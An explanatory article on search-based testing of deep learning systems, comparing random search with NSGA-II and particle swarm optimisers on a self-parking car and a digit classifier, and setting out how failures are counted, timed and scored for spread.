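# Search-based test generation for deep learning systems, and whether it beats random search

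## How a search for failing inputs is set up

Search-based testing looks for inputs that make software fail. A program proposes a test, runs it, measures how close the software came to failing and uses that measurement to choose the next test. This makes finding failures an optimisation problem. Engineers have long used the method on conventional code, and researchers now also apply it to deep learning systems such as image classifiers, driving systems and trained control agents. The behaviour of these systems comes from neural networks, which are large sets of numerical weights fitted to example data. The simplest alternative is to draw the tests at random. Whether an optimiser improves on random testing enough to justify its complexity depends on what the tester wants from the failures.

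*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), explains why deep learning systems need their own tests. A tester can read the rules of a conventional program and pick an input for each branch, but a neural network has no such branches to read because its decision logic is implicit in its weights. Nobody can enumerate its possible inputs, which are images, language or sensor readings. Each test also needs a correct answer to compare against, which usually means paying people to label data.

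Engineers usually test a network by measuring its accuracy on recorded examples that were not used in training. This test misses any conditions that were not recorded. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) used a public set of 5,614 road images for testing steering networks, all taken from one video with sunny weather throughout. A network that steers off the road in snow could score well on that set. With a simulator, an engineer can add snow, and the simulator computes the correct steering angle from the shape of the road, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

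### The parts of the problem

A tutorial by Fontes, Gay and colleagues (2022), *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation*, describes the general approach for ordinary code. The tester sets a measurable goal, typically to execute as many of the program's statements as possible, and a search algorithm looks for the inputs that best meet it. For deep learning systems, the goal is usually to make the system fail. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) formally define the problem in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* and illustrate it with a car that parks itself, which is also the example used here.

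The *system under test* is the system that the generated inputs are meant to make fail. In the example, it is an industrial automated valet parking system, which moves a driverless car along a precalculated path to a parking spot. It contains a path planner, a path follower and an object detector that uses lidar (laser range) data. In each simulated test, a pedestrian who is initially hidden behind an object crosses the car's path from the right.

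The *search space* is the set of all test inputs that the generator may produce. Three numbers describe a test of the parking system:

- the car's speed, between 0.3 and 3 metres per second;
- the pedestrian's speed, between 0.5 and 2 metres per second;
- the moment at which the pedestrian starts to walk, between 0 and 5 seconds.

Every combination of three values within those ranges is one test input, so the search space is a three-dimensional box. Whoever sets up the search chooses this box, and that choice limits which failures the search can find. The three variables here leave out rain, darkness and a second pedestrian, so no search of this box will find a failure that depends on them.

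A *fitness function* computes a number from a test run to measure how close the test came to a failure. The parking example uses two: the distance between car and pedestrian, adjusted so that a pedestrian directly in front of the car counts as more dangerous than one off to the side, and the car's speed when the two are closest. Both are needed because a car that stops just short of a pedestrian has behaved safely, and so has one that passes at full speed on the far side of the lot. With two numbers per test, an optimiser also needs a rule for deciding which of two tests is better. The usual rule is Pareto dominance, under which one test beats another if it is no worse on either number and better on at least one.

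The *test oracle* is the rule that decides whether a test passed or failed. For the parking system, it follows from a safety requirement that the car keep a certain distance from people and objects when it is above a certain speed. Sorokin and colleagues turned this requirement into thresholds on the two fitness values, and a run counts as a failure only if it crosses both. They used loose, medium and strict versions of the oracle, and the strict version requires a closer and faster encounter for a failure than the loose one does.

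The oracle decides only whether a run passes or fails, so a guided search relies on the fitness function to distinguish between passing runs. For example, if the pedestrian comes within four metres of the car in one run and within one metre in another, the oracle may pass both, but their fitness values will differ.

The *failure region* is the part of the search space whose inputs make the system fail, and the *failure rate* is the share of the search space that it takes up. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) notes that both are fixed but unknown before testing. It also reports that many researchers have found that failing inputs in conventional software tend to cluster in contiguous regions, so the neighbours of a failing input probably fail too. Guided search also relies on this clustering. If failures were scattered throughout the search space, an input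 that nearly fails would give no hint of where to look next.

The *budget* is the number of test executions, or the running time, that a generator may use. In the parking study, each algorithm could run the simulator 2,000 times per search.

A space this small can be tested by brute force. Sorokin and colleagues divided each of the three ranges into 25 values and ran all 15,625 combinations to map the failure region, so that they could judge the search algorithms against it. Under the loose oracle 558 combinations failed (about 3.6%), and under the strict oracle 62 failed (about 0.4%). They warn that running every combination will rarely be feasible elsewhere. Two more input variables at the same resolution would raise the count to nearly ten million. Ul Haq and colleagues described their driving scenarios with 32 attributes, including road type, vehicle speed and weather. Even with two values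 for each attribute, there would be over four billion combinations, before discarding those that physical limits or traffic rules exclude.

The second case of Sorokin and colleagues applies the same scheme to an image classifier, a network that identifies handwritten digits in images 28 pixels square. The generator takes a 5 that the network classifies correctly, represents its strokes as smooth curves, slightly moves one of the points that define a curve, and converts the result back into an image. The search uses two fitness values. The first is the network's confidence in the true label minus its highest confidence in any other label, which falls below zero once the network misclassifies the digit. The second is the average brightness of the strokes, which the search tries to lower to make the digit harder to read. The loosest oracle counts a failure only when the confidence difference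 drops below −0.5, so it ignores misclassifications by a smaller margin. In one example the deformed 5 still looks like a 5 to a person, but the network labels it an 8. The digit must stay legible to a person, because otherwise the network has made no mistake, but this is hard to guarantee. Sorokin and colleagues therefore limited how far the points could move, which makes illegible digits less likely but doesn't rule them out.

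### Single inputs and whole systems

The digit classifier and the parking system are tested at two different levels. In *model-level* testing, the tester gives an input to the network alone and compares its output with the right answer. In *system-level* testing, the network runs inside the larger system, usually in a simulator, and the tester checks what the whole system does. The terms are those used in *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of how well virtual tests of driving systems carry over to physical ones. Ul Haq and colleagues call the two levels offline and online testing.

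Testing a steering network in a simulator differs from testing it on a fixed list of images because the network's predictions affect its later inputs. The simulator renders an image, the network predicts a steering angle, the car moves accordingly, and the next image shows the road from the car's new position, so even small errors add up if they are in the same direction. Ul Haq and colleagues tested three publicly available steering networks both ways on the same simulated scenarios. They measured the average error in the steering angle on the fixed images (the model level) and the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane in the simulator (the system level), counting 1.5 metres or more as a safety violation. Large average errors always went with severe violations, but many violations occurred without a large average error, so the model-level test missed them.

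They then tried to learn the conditions under which the two levels agree, so that engineers could save time by skipping the simulation test in those cases. No condition they found predicted agreement with a probability above 71%, which is too low to rely on. The networks came from a 2016 competition and would be weak by present standards. But the feedback loop that caused the disagreement is part of driving itself, and a better network makes the individual errors smaller without removing the loop.

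System-level tests are therefore hard to avoid for anything that moves, and they are slow. Classifying one small image takes a fraction of a second, whereas the study by Ul Haq and colleagues took around 350 hours to simulate a little over 700 scenarios, or roughly half an hour each. The parking simulation was quicker. Sorokin and colleagues give two different totals for its 15,625 runs, about 43 hours and 86.8 hours, which work out at about ten or twenty seconds a run. A budget of 2,000 tests would take between five and a half and eleven hours at those speeds, but 1,000 hours, or about six weeks on one machine, at half an hour per test. When tests are that slow, running fewer of them saves much more time, and the optimiser's own computing time hardly matters.

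### Random search

*Random search* means drawing test inputs independently from the search space, without using the results or fitness values of earlier tests. For the parking system, the generator picks each of the three numbers uniformly from its range, runs the test, records the verdict and repeats with new numbers. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) defines random search as search that does not alter, combine or select among earlier tests. This definition excludes adaptive random testing (surveyed by Huang and colleagues), which draws several candidates at random and runs the one farthest from all tests so far.

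Because the draws are independent, three formulas describe what random search will find. Let *p* be the failure rate and *n* the number of draws. One draw misses the failure region with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Each draw produces one failure with probability *p* and none otherwise, so it adds *p* to the expected number of failures. The expected number over *n* draws is therefore *np*.

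The expected number of draws up to and including the first failure, *W*, is 1/*p*. The tester always makes one draw, and if that draw finds no failure, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the tester should expect *W* more. Hence *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*. Software testers call the three quantities the P-measure, the E-measure and the F-measure.

The two failure rates from the parking study give the following values.

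| | Loose oracle, *p* = 3.6% | Strict oracle, *p* = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in 2,000 draws | practically 100% | 99.97% |
| Expected number of failures in 2,000 draws | 72 | 8 |
| Expected wait for the first failure | about 28 draws | 250 draws |
| Draws needed for a 99% chance of a failure | 126 | 1,149 |

In the study, single runs of random search found 89 failures under the loose oracle and 10 under the strict one, both somewhat above the expected numbers. Some scatter is normal, and the failure rates are estimates from a grid.

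With 2,000 draws, random search is almost certain to find a failure even under the strict oracle, so comparing methods only on whether they find one would end in a tie. The number of draws needed to find the first failure is more informative, but it varies widely between runs. At a failure rate of 0.4%, the average is 250 draws, yet more than a third of random searches will still have found nothing by then. Those 250 draws take about forty minutes if each test takes ten seconds, and more than five days if each takes half an hour. If only one input in a million fails, 2,000 random draws have a 0.2% chance of hitting one, which leaves a method that can follow the fitness values towards the failure region far more room to improve on random search.

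The failure rate depends on the search space as well as on the parking system. Suppose the engineers let the pedestrian wait up to ten seconds instead of five, and no new failures appear in the added half of the range. The failure rate halves, and random search needs twice as many tests on average to find a failure, although the parking system has not changed. A result such as "search beat random by a factor of three" therefore applies only to the system, search space and oracle used in that experiment.

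Random search with uniform draws hits each part of the failure region in proportion to its size, on average. If the region includes a small separate pocket that takes up 0.1% of the search space, perhaps one where a slow pedestrian steps out late, 2,000 draws will hit it twice on average and have an 86% chance of hitting it at least once. Because the draws are independent, this chance is the same even if the search has already found dozens of failures elsewhere. A guided search concentrates its tests where earlier ones scored well, so it may never visit the pocket.

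### Why random search is the baseline

Sorokin and colleagues describe random search as a standard baseline in search-based software engineering, the field that applies optimisation to programming tasks. It is easy to implement, needs almost no tuning and takes almost no time to choose tests. The failures it finds also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, unlike those found by a guided search. Most importantly, comparing against it isolates the effect of the guidance, because both methods run the same simulator under the same oracle and only the guided search uses the results to choose the next test. For Sorokin and colleagues, an optimiser beating random search at finding failures is a sanity check that the problem is hard enough to need an optimiser.

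The check matters because results on conventional code are mixed. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025), a review of methods for testing small units of code, concludes that search-based methods are better, partly because they keep reaching new parts of a program when given more time, while random testing stagnates. Yet *Instance Space Analysis* cites earlier work in which random testing did at least as well as more sophisticated search on container classes, the code that implements lists, sets and similar structures. Both comparisons concern conventional programs, where success often means executing more of the code, so neither settles whether search beats random testing for a neural network in a simulator.

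For deep learning systems, "better than random" can mean that a method finds more failures within the budget, finds the first one sooner, or finds failures spread more widely over the failure region. A method can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another because failures cluster. Slight variations on a failing test will probably fail as well, so a generator can collect hundreds of failures that all show the same pedestrian stepping out at nearly the same moment. An engineer who needs one counterexample before a release wants speed, but finding every kind of situation in which the car is dangerous requires spread. In the parking study, the evolutionary optimiser found more failures than random search and found its first one sooner, but random search covered the failure region better.

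## How evolutionary and swarm optimisers choose the next test

The parking study compared random search with two optimisers, the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II and the particle swarm algorithm OMOPSO. In each round, both optimisers run a batch of tests, compare the fitness values and use the best tests so far to produce the next batch. NSGA-II recombines and alters good tests, whereas OMOPSO moves each test through the search space towards good ones. Both use Pareto dominance to decide which tests are good.

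### Comparing tests on two fitness values

Suppose four tests have run, and a lower value means a more dangerous test on both fitness functions. (If high values are the dangerous ones, as with the car's speed, the tester puts a minus sign in front.)

| Test | First value | Second value | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | none |
| B | 2 | 2 | none |
| C | 4 | 1 | none |
| D | 3 | 3 | B |

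B *dominates* D because it is better on both values. Being better on one and equal on the other would also have been enough. A is better than B on the first value but worse on the second, so neither dominates the other. There is no dominance in any of the remaining pairs either. The undominated values (1,4), (2,2) and (4,1) form the *Pareto front*, and the inputs that produced them form the *Pareto set*. For the parking system, those inputs would be three combinations of car speed, pedestrian speed and starting time. Strictly, both terms refer to all the inputs in the search space, but an optimiser has results only for the tests it has run, so it works with an approximation.

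A tester could instead minimise a weighted sum of the two values. With equal weights B wins, but more weight on the first value favours A and more weight on the second favours C. In *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, the paper that introduced NSGA-II, Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) point out that such a method finds one solution per run, so the user has to repeat it many times to find several. An algorithm that keeps a group of tests can approach different parts of the front in a single run.

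Dominance does not depend on the test oracle. If the oracle counts a failure whenever both values are below 3.5, then B and D fail while A and C pass, so the front includes two passing tests (A and C) and excludes a failing one (D). Sorokin and colleagues still count D, because they include every failure that occurs during a search, not just those in the final group. But once the optimiser drops D, it produces no more tests from it and is less likely to find other failures nearby.

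### One generation of NSGA-II

NSGA-II keeps a *population* of tests, and each round is a *generation*. In the parking study, a population of 40 over 50 generations used the full budget of 2,000 simulations.

Deb and colleagues draw the first population at random. For the parking system, Sorokin and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many equal slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice, so the tests don't bunch up by chance. For the digit classifier, they made the first 20 tests by slightly deforming a single image, so the search started from one small neighbourhood.

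The algorithm picks each parent by drawing two tests at random and keeping the better one, which is called a binary tournament. *Crossover* then combines two parents into new tests. In its simplest form, a new parking test might take the car's speed from one parent and both pedestrian variables from the other. For numeric variables, Deb and colleagues used a version that places the new values around those of the parents, at distances proportional to the gap between them. As the population concentrates in one area, the parents become more alike and these distances shrink. The crossover rate in the parking study was 0.6, so some parents went on to the next step without being combined.

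*Mutation* then makes random, usually small changes to the new tests. In the parking study, each of the three variables had a one-in-three chance of being changed, so on average one variable changed per test.

The simulator runs the 40 new tests, and the algorithm pools them with their 40 parents and sorts all 80 by dominance. The tests that no other test dominates form the first front. The algorithm sets these aside, and the tests that no remaining test dominates form the second front, and so on. The fast version of this sorting counts how many tests dominate each one and lowers the counts as it removes each front. The number of comparisons grows with the number of fitness functions times the square of the number of tests. For 80 tests and two functions, that is on the order of 13,000 comparisons, which take negligible time compared with a single simulation.

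Only 40 tests survive into the next generation. If the first front has 25 members and the second has 22, all 25 survive and 15 of the 22 take the remaining places. The paper's title calls the algorithm *elitist* because parents compete with their offspring, so a good test stays in the population until enough better or less crowded ones displace it.

The algorithm keeps the 15 tests from the front that have the largest *crowding distance*. For each fitness function, it sorts the front by value, takes the gap between each test's two neighbours and divides it by the range of that function. A test's crowding distance is the sum of these scaled gaps. The tests at either end get an infinite distance, so the algorithm picks them first.

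If the example gains a fifth test E with values (2.5, 1.8), the front becomes A, B, E and C, and both values range from 1 to 4. B's neighbours are A and E, so its crowding distance is (2.5 − 1)/3 + (4 − 1.8)/3, or about 1.23. E's neighbours are B and C, so its distance is (4 − 2)/3 + (2 − 1)/3 = 1. If only three tests can stay, the algorithm drops E because its crowding distance is smaller than B's. Tournaments use the same rule to choose between two tests from the same front.

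All of these distances are between fitness values, so crowding distance does not by itself spread the tests over the search space. For example, a slow pedestrian who sets off early and a fast one who sets off late may reach the car's path at the same moment and produce the same distance and speed. An engineer would want to know about both, but their fitness values are the same, so NSGA-II treats them as crowded and may drop one. Deb and colleagues note that one could calculate the distance between inputs instead, but they used fitness values in all their simulations. NSGA-II had a better spread than two rival algorithms on all nine of their mathematical problems, but they measured spread along the front, so this result is not evidence that the inputs were diverse.

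### Getting stuck

One of the nine problems, ZDT4, was designed to be hard for optimisers. It has about 800 billion *local* Pareto fronts, each better than anything close by, and only one is the true front. With a population of 100 and 25,000 evaluations, NSGA-II got stuck on a local front. Deb and colleagues explain that leaving one takes a large change to the input, which their mutation rarely made. When they changed the mutation setting so that new tests landed further from their parents, NSGA-II reached the true front within the same number of generations.

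The optimiser has to balance *exploration* (trying unfamiliar parts of the search space) against *exploitation* (trying variations on what already works). Larger mutations explore more, but they also waste more tests when the population is already in the right part of the space. A tester limited to 2,000 simulations can waste fewer tests, and has far less room to recover from a bad start, than one with the 25,000 evaluations used for NSGA-II.

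### One step of a particle swarm

Particle swarm optimisation grew out of a computer simulation of flocking birds. In *Particle Swarm Optimization*, Kennedy and Eberhart (1995) gave each simulated bird a memory of the best place it had visited and access to the best place any bird had found. The flock reliably converged on a "cornfield" at a fixed point on the screen, and Kennedy and Eberhart then simplified the simulation into a general optimiser.

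In testing, each *particle* is a test input that changes from round to round. It has a position *x*, which is its current input, and a velocity *v*, which is the amount by which that input last changed. The standard update, as Nebro, Durillo and colleagues (2009), in *SMPSO*, write it, is:

new *v* = *w* · *v* + *C*<sub>1</sub> · *r*<sub>1</sub> · (*p* − *x*) + *C*<sub>2</sub> · *r*<sub>2</sub> · (*g* − *x*)

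new *x* = *x* + new *v*

The first term is inertia, the share *w* of its previous velocity that the particle keeps. The second pulls the particle towards *p*, the best position it has had so far. The third pulls it towards *g*, the position of the *leader*, which is the best the whole swarm has found. *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> set the strength of the two pulls, and *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are random numbers between 0 and 1.

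One variable in the parking test is the time at which the pedestrian starts to walk. Suppose a particle is at 2.0 seconds and last moved by +0.4, its own best position is 2.5, and the leader is at 4.0. With *w* = 0.5, both *C*s equal to 2, and random numbers of 0.6 and 0.2, inertia contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the personal best 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the leader 2 × 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.8. These add up to a new velocity of 1.6, so in the next test the pedestrian starts at 3.6 seconds. The other two variables change in the same way.

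The 1995 formula had no inertia weight, so particles kept their whole previous velocity, and both *C*s were 2. Since a random number between 0 and 1 averages one half, each pull covers the distance to its target on average and overshoots it about half the time. Kennedy and Eberhart attributed much of the method's success to this overshooting, because it takes particles into unexplored parts of the space. When they removed the previous velocity from the formula, the swarm became poor at finding the best point overall. In their tests with unequal pulls, a stronger pull towards the personal best left isolated particles wandering, while a stronger pull towards the group's best made the swarm rush into local optima.

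The inertia weight *w*, a later addition, lets the tester adjust how strongly particles keep moving in their current direction. With no pulls, a particle would still have 35% of its velocity after ten steps at *w* = 0.9, but only 1% after two steps at *w* = 0.1. Particles can fly past a small failure region if the weight is high, or fail to leave the region they are in if it is low. Sorokin and colleagues compared a fixed weight with one that decreased during the run, so that the swarm explored first and searched locally later. The decreasing weight covered the failures better in their preliminary experiments, so they used it.

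Particles can also leave the search space. If the second random number in the example had been 0.9, the leader's pull would have been 3.6, the velocity 4.4 and the new starting time 6.4 seconds, which is outside the five-second range. An *absorbing* boundary puts the particle at 5.0 and sets its velocity to zero. The particle then stays there, repeating the same value, as long as its personal best and the leader are also at 5.0. A *reflecting* boundary reverses the velocity, so inertia carries the particle back inside on the next step. Sorokin and colleagues found that particles stuck to the edges and coverage was lower with an absorbing boundary, so they chose a reflecting one.

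### What OMOPSO adds

With two fitness values there is usually no single best position, so the swarm has no obvious leader. *Improving PSO-Based Multi-objective Optimization Using Crowding, Mutation and ∈-Dominance* (Sierra and Coello Coello, 2005) introduced OMOPSO, which keeps an archive of undominated positions as possible leaders. Different particles can then follow different leaders towards different parts of the front. When the archive is too full, OMOPSO uses crowding to decide which positions to remove. According to Nebro and colleagues, it uses the crowding distance from NSGA-II, so it too keeps the leaders apart in fitness values and not in inputs. OMOPSO also limits the final set of solutions with a looser form of dominance, which treats a new solution as redundant if an existing one is at least as good within a small margin.

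OMOPSO's other addition is mutation. The first 30% of the particles get mutations whose possible size stays the same throughout the run, the next 30% get mutations whose possible size shrinks over the run, and the remaining 40% get none. In a swarm of 40, as in the parking study, these groups contain 12, 12 and 16 particles. The first kind of mutation keeps some particles exploring late in the search, when most have gathered around the leaders.

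Reflection does not fully solve the boundary problem, because velocities can still grow too large. Nebro and colleagues recorded one variable of an OMOPSO particle on ZDT4. The variable was limited to values from −5 to 5, but its velocity exceeded 20 in both directions, so the particle kept landing on the limits and the search gained nothing from those evaluations. Their algorithm, SMPSO, damps the velocity and caps it at half the variable's range. For the pedestrian's starting time, the cap would be 2.5 seconds, so the particle that overshot to 6.4 would have reached only 4.5. Over 100 runs of 25,000 evaluations on ZDT4, the median error of the front was 5.79 for OMOPSO and 0.006 for SMPSO. The gap was much smaller on most of the other problems, and a test generator's search space may not resemble ZDT4. Still, a swarm can perform poorly because of its velocity settings, and not only because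 of the idea of guiding the search.

### Rewarding novelty and adding random tests

Neither algorithm described so far rewards finding failures with varied inputs. *Novelty search* rewards a test for being far from earlier tests and, in its pure form, ignores how close the test came to failing. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) combines it with NSGA-II in a tool called DeepJanus, which looks for the boundary between inputs that a system handles correctly and inputs that it does not. Novelty search is meant to spread the tests along the whole boundary, because an ordinary evolutionary search can concentrate on a small part of the input space when a local optimum attracts tests from a wide area around it.

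Sorokin and colleagues borrowed the idea for a diversified version of NSGA-II. This version keeps an archive of earlier tests and adds a third fitness function, the distance from a test's input to that archive. In the four-test example, D was worse than B on both values. If D is further from the archive than B is, B no longer dominates it, so D can survive and produce offspring. A harmless test in an unexplored part of the search space can survive the same way, so some of the budget goes to tests that are unusual but harmless.

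A new test enters the archive only if its distance to the nearest archived test exceeds a threshold, which keeps the archive from filling up with near-copies. Sorokin and colleagues set the threshold to the smallest distance between failing inputs, which was 0.29 for the parking system and 1.77 for the digits. Calculating it requires known failures, which a tester starting on a new system doesn't have. The distance also depends on the units. The pedestrian's starting time varies by 5 seconds and speed by only 1.5 metres per second, so unless the tester rescales these variables, a novelty reward favours differences in starting time.

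*Repopulation* is simpler. In each generation, the algorithm replaces the most dominated tests with new ones. Riccio and Tonella added it to DeepJanus to help the search escape when it stagnates, and the version in the parking study draws the replacements at random. Suppose 4 of every 40 tests are replacements, or 200 in a budget of 2,000. Those 200 draws have an 18% chance of hitting a separate failure pocket that takes up 0.1% of the search space, compared with 86% for 2,000 random draws. A hit may also lead to no further failures. If the new test's fitness values are poor compared with those of the evolved population, the next selection removes it before it has any offspring. The novelty reward can keep it in the population longer, which is a good reason to use the two together.

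### What the fitness function has to provide

Each mechanism helps only under certain conditions, and each contains a different amount of chance.

| Mechanism | What it needs in order to help | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| First population | Nothing from the fitness function | The tests themselves |
| Ranking by dominance | Passing tests score better the closer they come to failing | Which tests meet in a tournament |
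| Crossover | A good value of one variable stays good when the others change | The pairing and the new values |
| Mutation | Similar inputs have similar fitness values | The size and direction of the change |
| Crowding distance | Different kinds of failure have different fitness values | Nothing |
| Particle movement | Fitness improves on the way to the personal best and the leader | The strength of each pull |
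| Novelty reward | A meaningful distance between inputs | Nothing |
| Repopulation | Newcomers score well enough to survive | The replacement tests |

Driving tests can easily violate the condition for crossover. A near miss happens when the car and the pedestrian reach the same place at the same time, so it depends on all three variables together. One near miss may combine a fast car with an early pedestrian, and another a slow car with a late one. If crossover puts the fast car with the late pedestrian, the car has gone by before the pedestrian arrives. Deb and colleagues built a problem with this kind of dependence, in which progress required changing all the variables together in a particular way. After 500 generations, NSGA-II had found some solutions close to the true front and come closer than the two algorithms it was compared with, but the researchers concluded that such problems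 remain difficult.

Nearly every mechanism involves chance, but only the first population and the random replacements count as random search here, because only they ignore earlier results. Mutation and the random pulls in a swarm take random steps from places the search has already reached. The distinction matters when comparing how soon each method finds a failure. If the first 40 parking tests were independent uniform draws, they would have a 77% chance of including a failure under the loose oracle, before any guidance had started. Under the strict oracle the chance would be 15%, so the optimiser would have more opportunity to find a failure sooner than random search.

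If the fitness function gives every passing test the same score, it can't guide the search until a failure is found. No passing test dominates another, so NSGA-II chooses survivors more or less arbitrarily and keeps producing tests near them. A swarm likewise gathers around a leader that is no better than the other particles. Both can then do worse than random search, which keeps sampling the whole space.

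## How test generators are scored

Each run of a generator produces a list of failing tests, and researchers score these lists by several different criteria.

### Failures and violated requirements

The simplest score is the number of failing tests found within the budget. Near-copies count in full, so a generator can raise its score by staying in a failure region once it has found one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 driving scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 were logically equivalent to those four and differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

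The number of failures found also depends on how many tests each generator ran. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compared guided search with random search on models that interpret images of a car's interior. On one of them, Moondream2, guided search averaged 287 tests and random search 200. If half the tests had failed for both, guided search would have found about 43 more failures without choosing its tests any better. The study therefore also reports the share of each generator's tests that failed.

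When a system must meet several requirements, such as avoiding collisions, staying in its lane and stopping at red lights, a tester can count how many of them the system violates at least once in a generator's tests. A hundred different ways of colliding still count as one violation. The parking system has only one safety requirement, so every generator that finds any failure gets the same score.

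Some studies also average the measurements used to decide whether a test failed. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) counts collisions and also averages values such as the smallest distance to another object and the shortest time to collision. A generator can score well on these averages by producing many near misses and no collisions.

### Speed

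The usual measure of speed is the F-measure, the number of tests up to and including the first failure. *VPP-ART* (2021), a study of adaptive random testing, measured it by running each generator until it found a failure. With a fixed budget, some runs may end without a failure, and leaving them out of the average can be misleading. Suppose one generator always finds its first failure at test 100, while another finds it at test 50 in half its runs and never in the rest. The second generator would then look twice as fast.

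Sorokin and colleagues counted iterations instead of individual tests. This is less precise because, with a population of 40, a first failure in the second generation could be any test from the 41st to the 80th.

Testers who pay for simulator time may care more about the time per failure, which depends on which steps are timed. *SimFusion* (2026), a method that tests driving systems with simulators of differing fidelity, took 44 seconds per confirmed failure, not counting the time to prepare the predictor it relies on. Spreading that preparation time over six searches raised the figure to 62 seconds. A rival method that used a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the system under test, took 99 seconds including the model's training. If a tester ran only one of the six searches and it found a sixth of the failures, preparing the predictor would add 108 seconds per failure instead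 of 18, for a total of about 150.

### Spread

To measure how varied the failures are, a tester can average the distances between all pairs of failing tests. The result depends on the kind of distance. Sorokin and colleagues list two earlier comparisons of evolutionary search with random search that came to opposite conclusions. Ebadi and colleagues (2021) used straight-line distance and found that evolutionary search produced more diverse tests. Humeniuk and colleagues (2023) found that random search produced more diverse tests, using Jaccard similarity, which measures how much two tests have in common. The two studies also tested different systems, so the measure may not be the only reason they disagree.

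A more basic weakness is that the average is highest when the failures sit at opposite ends of the search space, even if nothing lies between them. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, point out the same problem with standard deviation as a measure of diversity. Two groups of near-identical images can score higher than a set in which every image is different, if the groups are far apart.

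A *feature map* divides tests into cells according to properties that a person can recognise, such as the thickness of a digit's strokes. The score is the share of cells that contain a failure, so further failures in the same cell add nothing. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, used such maps to guide a generator towards failures with varied features. The share is hard to interpret on its own because nobody knows how many cells could contain a failure. A generator that finds failures in 30 of 100 cells may have found every kind of failure on the map or only a third of them. Sorokin and colleagues also object that a map measures coverage of features, not inputs, so filling many cells does not guarantee that the generator has covered the search space.

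Other studies use an algorithm to group similar failures into clusters. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models* converted the scenes from all runs into lists of numbers, clustered them, and measured both the share of clusters each method reached (coverage) and how evenly its failures were distributed among them (entropy). If a generator puts 96 of its 100 failures in one cluster and one in each of four others, it has reached all five clusters, but its entropy is only 0.14 on a scale where 1 means a perfectly even distribution. *SimFusion* reports an average coverage of 94% and an average entropy of 0.45. If its entropy uses the same scale, the method reached nearly every kind of failure but found some kinds far more often than others.

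If clusters are formed from the failures that the compared methods found, a kind of failure that every method missed has no cluster, so missing it doesn't lower any method's score.

### Coverage Inverted Distance

Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), which Sorokin and colleagues introduced for the parking study, compares the failures a generator found with a map of where failures occur. It requires a *reference set* *Z*, a list of known failing inputs spread over the failure region. For each of them, one measures the distance to the nearest failure in the generator's set *A*, and CID is the average of these distances:

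CID(*A*, *Z*) = (1/|*Z*|) · Σ<sub>*z* in *Z*</sub> *d*<sub>*z*</sub>

*d*<sub>*z*</sub> = min<sub>*a* in *A*</sub> √(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*z*<sub>*j*</sub> − *a*<sub>*j*</sub>)²)

Here |*Z*| is the number of reference failures, and *j* runs over the input variables. In the general definition, *p* sets the type of distance and *q* sets the type of average. The version above uses *p* = 2 (straight-line distance) and *q* = 1 (the ordinary average). A lower CID is better, and it is zero only if the generator found every reference failure exactly. CID is undefined for a run that found no failures, so the evaluator needs a separate rule for those runs.

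Sorokin and colleagues illustrate the measure on a square with sides of length 1 that contains two separate failure regions. A test set with a few points in each region has a CID of 0.163. A set that covers one region densely but misses the other scores worse, at 0.237, and one that covers both well scores 0.084.

For the parking system, the reference set is all the failures found by running the 15,625 combinations on the grid, a method called *grid sampling*. A grid with *k* values for each of *n* variables takes *k*<sup>*n*</sup> runs, so each additional variable multiplies the number of runs by *k*. Ten variables with ten values each would need ten billion runs, or over 3,000 years at ten seconds a run.

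Sorokin and colleagues argue that the error in CID shrinks in proportion to the spacing of the grid, though in three dimensions halving the spacing takes about eight times as many runs. The argument assumes that every separate failure region contains at least one grid point. They could not confirm this for their grid, since a small region may lie between the points. As a check, they rebuilt the reference set at other resolutions and with a different sampling method, and random search had the best average CID on the parking system each time.

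Because the reference set takes so much computation, they recommend CID for researchers comparing algorithms, not for engineers testing a product. An engineer who had computed the reference set would already know where the failures are. For larger search spaces, they suggest computing the reference set with a surrogate model, although the model's errors would then affect the scores.

### The same failures under different scores

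Suppose a test has a single input between 0 and 1, and the reference failures are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which form two regions. Three generators return these failing tests:

- A: 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22
- B: 0.2, 0.8
- C: 0.1, 0.9

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average distance between failures | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cells filled, range cut into halves | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
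| Cells filled, range cut into fifths | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| CID (lower is better) | 0.317 | 0.067 | 0.10 |

A has the most failures, C the largest average distance and B the best CID. For B, the distances from the six reference failures to the nearest test are 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which average 0.067. C's tests lie at the outer edges of the two regions, so the inner reference failures at 0.3 and 0.7 are 0.2 from the nearest test. A misses the upper region, and the distances from the three reference failures there, 0.48, 0.58 and 0.68, make up most of its score.

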